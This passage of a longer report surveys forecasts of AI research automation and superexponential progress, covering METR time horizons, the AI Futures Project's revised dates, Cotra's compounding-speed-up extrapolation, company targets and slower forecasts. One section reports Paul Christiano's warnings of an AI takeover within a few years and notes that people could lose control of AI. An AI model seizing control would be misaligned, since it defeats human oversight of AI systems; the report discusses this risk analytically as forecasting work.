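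| 4 | 1% | 69 hours | 101% |
| 5 | 0% | infinite | |

Reliability improves by the same small amount every year, but the time horizon grows superexponentially and then becomes infinite. (Real systems don't have a fixed failure rate. If they did, the 50% time horizon would be only about three times the 80% one, and for Mythos Preview it is at least five times.)

An infinite time horizon would mean only that AI could do tasks like those in METR's set with perfect reliability, however long they were. These are mostly routine computer tasks for professionals. Ord points out that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and that other systems might do much harder tasks with far less computing. A superexponential trend in time horizons is therefore weak evidence that innovation is becoming superexponential. This objection matters less for forecasts of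 an automated coder, because that milestone mostly requires reliability on long programming tasks.

### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project's forecasts became later during 2025 and much earlier during 2026.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | "AI 2027" timelines model | Superhuman coder | December 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
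| Around the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Top-expert-dominating AI | 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

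The dates are medians unless the table gives a probability. A superhuman coder is slightly more capable than an automated coder. The April change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reports that Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. The recent forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

The group also compares events with its original scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August they put it at 70% to 90%. On average, the scenario was a little too fast.

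METR's assessment of Anthropic caused most of the change in November. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of "AI 2027". In August even their most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. They then recalculated the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
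|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Apply a simple model by Tom Davidson, if a software explosion is possible | during 2027 |
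| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of that data. In August, the group was also encouraged that three methods agreed, but it then moved its forecasts forward by a year or more because of a single report.

The February date is the most doubtful. The group had to discard more than 96% of the model's runs to get it, even in the most aggressive version. The remaining runs fit the new estimate, but some may do so for the wrong reasons. In the typical remaining run, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the *TASTE* test, in which newer models chose between research proposals no better than chance. However, Halstead cites preliminary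 results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 equalled expert humans at research judgements that a computer could check. When the group also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the model gave later dates. The group couldn't establish why its August forecast had been so far off.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra reached a similarly early date with a much simpler argument. If AI has made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, they now do what was once a year's work in little more than a month. By default, Cotra expects better AI to speed them up further, which will bring still better AI sooner. If this compounds, the "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year.

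Suppose that the pace of progress doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, and that each further doubling requires the same amount of progress as that one did. As in Solomonoff's argument, each doubling then takes half as long as the one before (6 months, 3, 1.5 and so on), so the pace becomes infinite a year later, in October 2027.

The result changes greatly if the doublings get harder. If each requires 50% more progress than the one before, the next takes 9 months and the whole series takes three years. If each requires twice as much progress as the one before, the pace doubles once a year and never becomes infinite, although growth is still superexponential. If the pace rose only once, as some readings of METR's graph suggest, there is no series of doublings to extrapolate.

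Cotra stressed that the tenfold figure is very uncertain, and had not seen the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. So the one-year date is best understood as a scenario in which the acceleration compounds with little resistance, rather than as a median forecast.

### Warnings and company targets

Forbes Australia (November 2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in a later interview Christiano thought a takeover could come within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security had improved. These warnings are compatible with Cotra's extrapolation, but they are about a takeover, not superexponential progress. People could lose control of AI before its progress became superexponential,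 or keep control afterwards. A 20% chance of a takeover would also be a high risk, so the three-year warning doesn't imply that Christiano's median date for a takeover falls within that period.

AI companies have set dates too. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it might completely fail. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI", its term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%, though that estimate is older than METR's assessment.

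Company leaders' recent forecasts have been fairly good, even though companies have a reason to sound optimistic because they need investors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months. If OpenAI's goal slipped in the same proportion, its automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2033. Nobody has tested whether this pattern holds for forecasts so far ahead.

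### Slower forecasts

METR's simpler model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. It forecasts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. A small model is easier to understand and less likely to fit noise in the data, but it leaves out details that may matter. METR's model came out in February 2026, before Mythos Preview and METR's work at Anthropic, so the same method might now give an earlier date.

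Ege Erdil, co-author of the paper on explosive growth and now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much slower path. In a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would set off a software explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the software loop. Erdil accepts that better AI will improve AI research, but sees too little evidence that this could continue through many orders of magnitude with fixed computing power and little new real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks automated researchers would soon overcome current weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data. Existing estimates of r and of the bottlenecks can't settle this. Both still agreed that even Erdil's figure was high enough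 to require a serious plan.

Other forecasters fall between them. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects superintelligence by 2030, but thought earlier in the year that it was most of a decade away.

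### Three different dates

Some of these forecasts seem to conflict only because they are about different events. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the claims that AI will soon automate its own development, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. For the question of superexponential growth, three dates matter:

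| Event | What would show it | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| AI research is automated | A leading company no longer needs human researchers | 2027 (Lifland and colleagues); March 2028 (OpenAI's goal); about 2032 (METR's simpler model) |
| AI progress becomes superexponential | The percentage growth rate of AI software keeps rising | Possibly under way, if Cotra's extrapolation holds; 10–20% chance of a software explosion within three years (Erdil) |
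| Economic growth becomes superexponential | The percentage growth rate of output keeps rising | No direct median forecast |

The first two events could happen in either order. The growth rate can rise as AI takes over a growing share of research, even while people still do some of the work. A company could also automate all its research and, if r is below 1, get a burst of progress that fades.

The third date could be much later than the others, or never come. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will change the physical world slowly. To make this disagreement concrete, Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would then make in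 each calendar year.

If physical tests take up half the time in battery research and AI can neither shorten nor avoid them, AI can at most double the rate of progress, and progress won't keep accelerating. If AI could replace most of the tests with simulations, or build robots that ran thousands of them at once, progress might become ten or more times faster and keep accelerating.

Pueyo's claim was about innovation across the economy, so the third date is the closest match. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would complete only part of his first step, because AI would still have to spread the new way of innovating to fields where progress depends on factories, field trials and patients. When economists were surveyed about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was only 3.5%. Many of them could accept the AI Futures Project's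 date for automated research without changing their growth forecasts.
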